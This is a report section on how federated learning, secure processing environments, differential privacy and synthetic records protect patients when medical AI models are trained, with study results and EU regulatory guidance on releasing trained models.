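Four methods of protecting patients during training bear on the argument for looser rules, which rests on the assumption that developers can build better models only if patients get less protection. Federated learning and secure processing environments let developers train on records without taking them away, usually with little loss of accuracy. Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal about any one patient, but often makes the model noticeably worse. Synthetic records can replace real ones for some purposes, though they can still leak information about real patients.

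### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, several hospitals train one model without sending their records to anyone. The work goes in rounds:

1. A coordinator, such as the company, sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, which changes the model's parameters.
3. The hospitals send back the new parameters, but no scans or reports.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters and sends out the result for the next round.

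The standard version, federated averaging, gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

w = Σ_k (n_k / n) × w_k

Here *w_k* is the value of a parameter after training at hospital *k*, *n_k* is the number of scans at that hospital, *n* is the total number of scans, and *w* is the new shared value.

Suppose the three hospitals in the company's order hold 250,000, 150,000 and 100,000 scans. After one round, one parameter is 0.40 at the first hospital, 0.50 at the second and 0.70 at the third. The new shared value is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.49. A simple average would be 0.53, because it would count the smallest hospital as much as the largest. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter, often over hundreds of rounds.

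Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, tried the method on 22,234 people with HIV at six clinics in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. They compared it with training at each clinic alone and with pooled training, which puts all the records in one place. These are the AUCs for the best federated and best pooled versions:

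| Outcome to predict | Each clinic alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Death within 3 years | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Tuberculosis within 1 year | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| AIDS-related cancer within 1 year | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Federated training came within 0.004 of pooled training or slightly beat it. But the clinics gained little from working together by either method. Haiti, which had 13,456 of the patients, gained almost nothing, while the small clinics gained more. When the team created artificial clinics with very different patients, federated training did worse than each clinic training alone.

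The federation was also a simulation. Jackson and colleagues already had all the records and divided them by clinic, so they did not test whether six clinics in five countries could run such a network.

Other recent studies have similar results. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), models for 25 centres averaged an AUC of 0.872 with either federated or pooled training and 0.845 when each centre trained alone. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, found that the gains at 21 Brazilian hospitals were concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. The pattern also held for X-rays in *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, where one hospital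 with few images cut its average error in measuring an angle of the lower spine from 16.5 to 6.9 degrees.

Small differences between federated and pooled training don't mean much. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), federated training scored higher with 10 sites (0.603 to 0.555), but pooled training scored higher with 50 (0.613 to 0.597). Comparisons can also be unfair. According to *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), one earlier study used the federated model from its last round but the pooled model from its best one.

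The evidence is less encouraging for models of patient histories, like Epic's Comet. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) trained such models at three institutions. Federated training worked nearly as well as pooled training, but neither was much better than training on one institution's complete data. This is probably because what a model learned at one institution was of limited use at another, which sharing the records would not have changed.

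The extra time federated training takes varies widely. A study cited in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* found that federated training took about nine times as long as pooled training. But in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two centres that trained a model on children's scans spent less than 3% of the training time on communication. Each hospital also needs suitable computers, staff to run them, and data in the same format as the other hospitals' data.

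Federated learning creates no central copy of patient records that could leak, but it does not guarantee that the model parameters are anonymous. An attacker can sometimes work out details of individual patients from a hospital's update. Encryption can hide each update from the coordinator, but the finished model may still have memorised some records.

### Inside a secure processing environment

Secure processing environments do the reverse of federated learning, since the records go to one protected place and the developer works there. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, describe how this should work under the European Health Data Space:

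1. The access body links the records and replaces names with codes in an environment of its own.
2. An operator creates an isolated virtual computer for the project and loads the data.
3. The company's engineers log in remotely, bring in their code and train the model.
4. When they want to take something out, the access body checks it.
5. At the end of the project, the operator deletes or archives the contents.

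This makes it much harder to copy files in bulk, as happened with UK Biobank's data, but it does not stop an authorised engineer from reading a patient's record or photographing the screen. Estonia's environment, at the University of Tartu, has no general internet connection and continuously records users' screens, according to *Data Resource Profile*. Lehväslaiho and colleagues oppose logging everything users do because, they say, it invades researchers' privacy and produces more data than anyone can analyse. They would rather put the effort into making exports safe.

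Computing power and data transfer are practical limits. The company's 500,000 scans would take up about 75 terabytes, far more than a typical table of diagnosis codes. Finland's older transfer service accepted files of up to 4 gigabytes, so the company would have had to split its scans into at least 18,750 files. A newer service handles at least a terabyte at a time, and more if the user tells Findata in advance.

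Finland's national computing centre, CSC, is also connecting its secure environment to a supercomputer. The system, which was still in early testing in February 2026, copies a project's data to a reserved part of the machine, cuts off all access until the job is done, and then wipes that part. Estonia's environment already has graphics processors and can run large language models. Secure environments can therefore have powerful computers, given enough investment.

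### Can the trained model leave?

Only non-personal data may leave a secure environment, so a company can take out its model's parameters, or *weights*, only if the access body accepts that they are anonymous.

Official guidance is not entirely consistent on whether models can leave a secure processing environment. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025), in *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment*, tell users that only aggregated, anonymised results can leave, which could be read as excluding models. Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026), in *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies*, expect some models to leave after a check and refer to Findata's criteria for judging them. Both TEHDAS2 documents are non-binding.

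The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026, offer a clearer test of anonymity. A model can fail if someone can use it to learn something about a particular person that comes from that person's own data. The chance of this must be insignificant but need not be zero.

One way to check is to train the model twice, with and without the 63-year-old woman's scan. Both versions can reveal things about her that they learned from patients in general, but if only the version trained on her scan reveals that she had cancer, it learned this from her scan. A detector that finds a nodule when a doctor gives it her new scan would pass, because a good detector trained without her earlier scan would find it too.

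Under the draft, a model can also fail to count as anonymous if it exposes a single patient, and a contract that forbids attacks is not enough by itself to make it anonymous. A model that is anonymous today can become personal data later if attacks improve, which is a serious risk for a company that has already sold its detector to hundreds of hospitals.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of 500,000 patients, so the access bodies will need faster checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that runs simulated attacks on a finished model and measures what they reveal. A good result shows that the known attacks failed, though a new one might succeed. Lehväslaiho and colleagues note that the regulation sets no method for checking exports, and that checking a complex mixture of data can be "outright impossible".

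Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that large models are hard to assess. They say that when an assessment isn't feasible, the developer should train on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one patient's record can affect the outcome of training. It uses the same comparison as the EDPB's test:

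P(outcome with her scan) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without her scan) + δ

The same limit applies when the two probabilities are swapped. The *privacy parameter*, ε (epsilon), sets how far they can differ, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The other term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's scan was in the training data. The table shows how confident the model could make them in the worst case, ignoring δ:

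| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Outsider's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 is therefore a weak guarantee on paper, although real attacks usually do much worse than the worst case.

To achieve a given ε, the training program caps how much each scan can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. Each pass through the data uses more of the *privacy budget*, the total ε the developer will accept. The caps and the noise also hide some of what the model should learn.

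*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) measured the loss for models that had already learned from other images. One had started with ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and another with medical images from the American MIMIC collection:

| Images used in earlier training | AUC without differential privacy | AUC with ε of 8.2–8.6 | AUC with ε of 0.7–1.0 |
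|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.888 | 0.766 | 0.745 |
| Medical images | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.839 |

Most of the loss came with the weak guarantee, and a much stronger one lowered performance by only about two more points. If the scaling formula has b = 0.3 and a floor of zero, and error is measured as 1 − AUC, the drop from 0.888 to 0.766 is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the training data, and the drop from 0.900 to 0.858 is equivalent to losing about two-thirds. A higher floor would make both data losses larger. A rule that required differential privacy could therefore cancel out a very large advantage in data.

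Earlier training on medical images reduces the loss, but the guarantee does not cover the patients in those images unless the developer protects that stage too. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested models, including some with protection at both stages, on 120,068 chest X-rays. It found that the kind of images used in the earlier training affected the trade-off between privacy and utility more than the way the model learned from them.

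Accuracy may fall most for small groups of patients. If 500 of the 500,000 scans show a rare type of nodule, those scans can supply at most about 0.1% of the total adjustment once the program has capped each scan's influence, and the noise can easily obscure that contribution.

There is little evidence on whether differential privacy widens gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that most studies that compared groups used only one value of ε, which sets the strength of the protection, so they can't show how the gaps change as protection gets stronger. In 2024 Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues reported in *Communications Medicine* that training on X-rays and CT scans with differential privacy mostly did not widen gaps by age or sex, but they saw signs that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses and some groups.

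Differential privacy can also protect the updates in federated learning. However, *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* cites a study of 31 American hospitals in which strong guarantees were harder to achieve with federated training than with pooled training. This is probably because each hospital has to hide a patient among its own patients, rather than among the much larger number at all 31.

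### Synthetic records

A *synthetic record* describes a patient who does not exist. To make one, a developer trains a generator on real records, then uses it to produce new ones with similar patterns. In one common design, a second model is trained to distinguish the generator's records from real ones, and the generator improves until the second model can't. In another design, called diffusion, the developer adds noise to real records and trains a model to remove it. The model can then turn pure noise into a plausible record.

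*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared three generators. The researchers trained prediction models on the synthetic records and tested them on real patients. They also ran a *membership inference attack*, which tries to tell whether a real patient's record was in the generator's training data. On AI-READI, one of the two collections they used, the results were:

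| Generator | AUC of the prediction model on real patients | AUC of the attack (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| EMR-WGAN | 0.747 | 0.501 |
| RLSyn | 0.873 | 0.544 |
| EHRDiff | 0.871 | 0.601 |

The safest generator produced the least useful records. On the other collection, MIMIC-IV, the attack did no better than guessing against any of the three generators, and models trained on records from the two better ones had AUCs of just over 0.9. A generator that is safe on one hospital's records may therefore not be safe on another's.

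Synthetic records can leak patient data when the generator nearly copies a real patient's record. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) tests for this by finding the synthetic record closest to each real one. If patients in the training data tend to have much closer matches than other patients, an attacker can tell the two groups apart.

An average privacy score can hide a few people who are badly exposed. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025), a study of machine learning in general, therefore focused on the most vulnerable examples. One method it tested selects a small, representative set of the training data. Some examples that were safe in the full collection became much easier to detect in the smaller set.

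The law doesn't treat synthetic records as automatically anonymous. The EDPB's draft applies the same test to them as to AI models. A developer can train the generator with differential privacy, but this loses some accuracy.

Synthetic records also can't supply what the original data lack. If a sign of early cancer never appeared in a hospital's archive, a generator trained on that archive can't add it, even if it produces a million pancreatic scans. Synthetic records are more useful for testing software before the real data arrive. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that access bodies publish synthetic or anonymised test files before anyone applies for a permit. A company could then use them to find errors in its software while it waits for the real scans.

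### How far the methods close the gap

These methods greatly reduce the loss of accuracy that people often associate with strict rules. A model trained in a secure environment can be as good as one trained on the company's own computers if the environment has enough computing power. Federated models are usually almost as good as models trained on pooled data. Differential privacy causes a large loss, but a European company would need it mainly if the access body would not release the model without it. HIPAA does not require it of an American company that buys de-identified scans, so that company keeps an advantage in speed and convenience.

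None of the methods gives a hospital permission to use the records. Under the GDPR, federated training on coded scans still uses personal data, and the EDPB's draft says that even anonymizing data needs a legal basis. In China, keeping identifiable scans in the hospital does not remove the need for consent.

Federated learning could help most with cross-border studies. The Atlantic Council regards moving European data abroad for global datasets as a legal liability, and federated training would keep the records in Europe. But a hospital would still have to either show that the model updates it sent abroad were anonymous or follow the rules on exporting personal data.

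Europe's safeguards can also conflict with each other. Finland's secure environments do not let model parameters enter or leave automatically, which keeps Finland out of federated projects, according to *Reality Check*. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose that trusted environments exchange updates among themselves and that the finished model leave only after a check. The regulation does not require access bodies to offer this, and the proposal would need a single permit covering all the data, approved by every access body involved.

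Hospitals also need a reason to take part. In the studies from Latin America, the sites with the most patients gained the least from a shared model, although developers need those sites most. A large hospital would have to prepare its data, buy computers and accept some legal risk for a model hardly better than one it could train alone. Someone will probably have to pay it to join unless the law requires it to.
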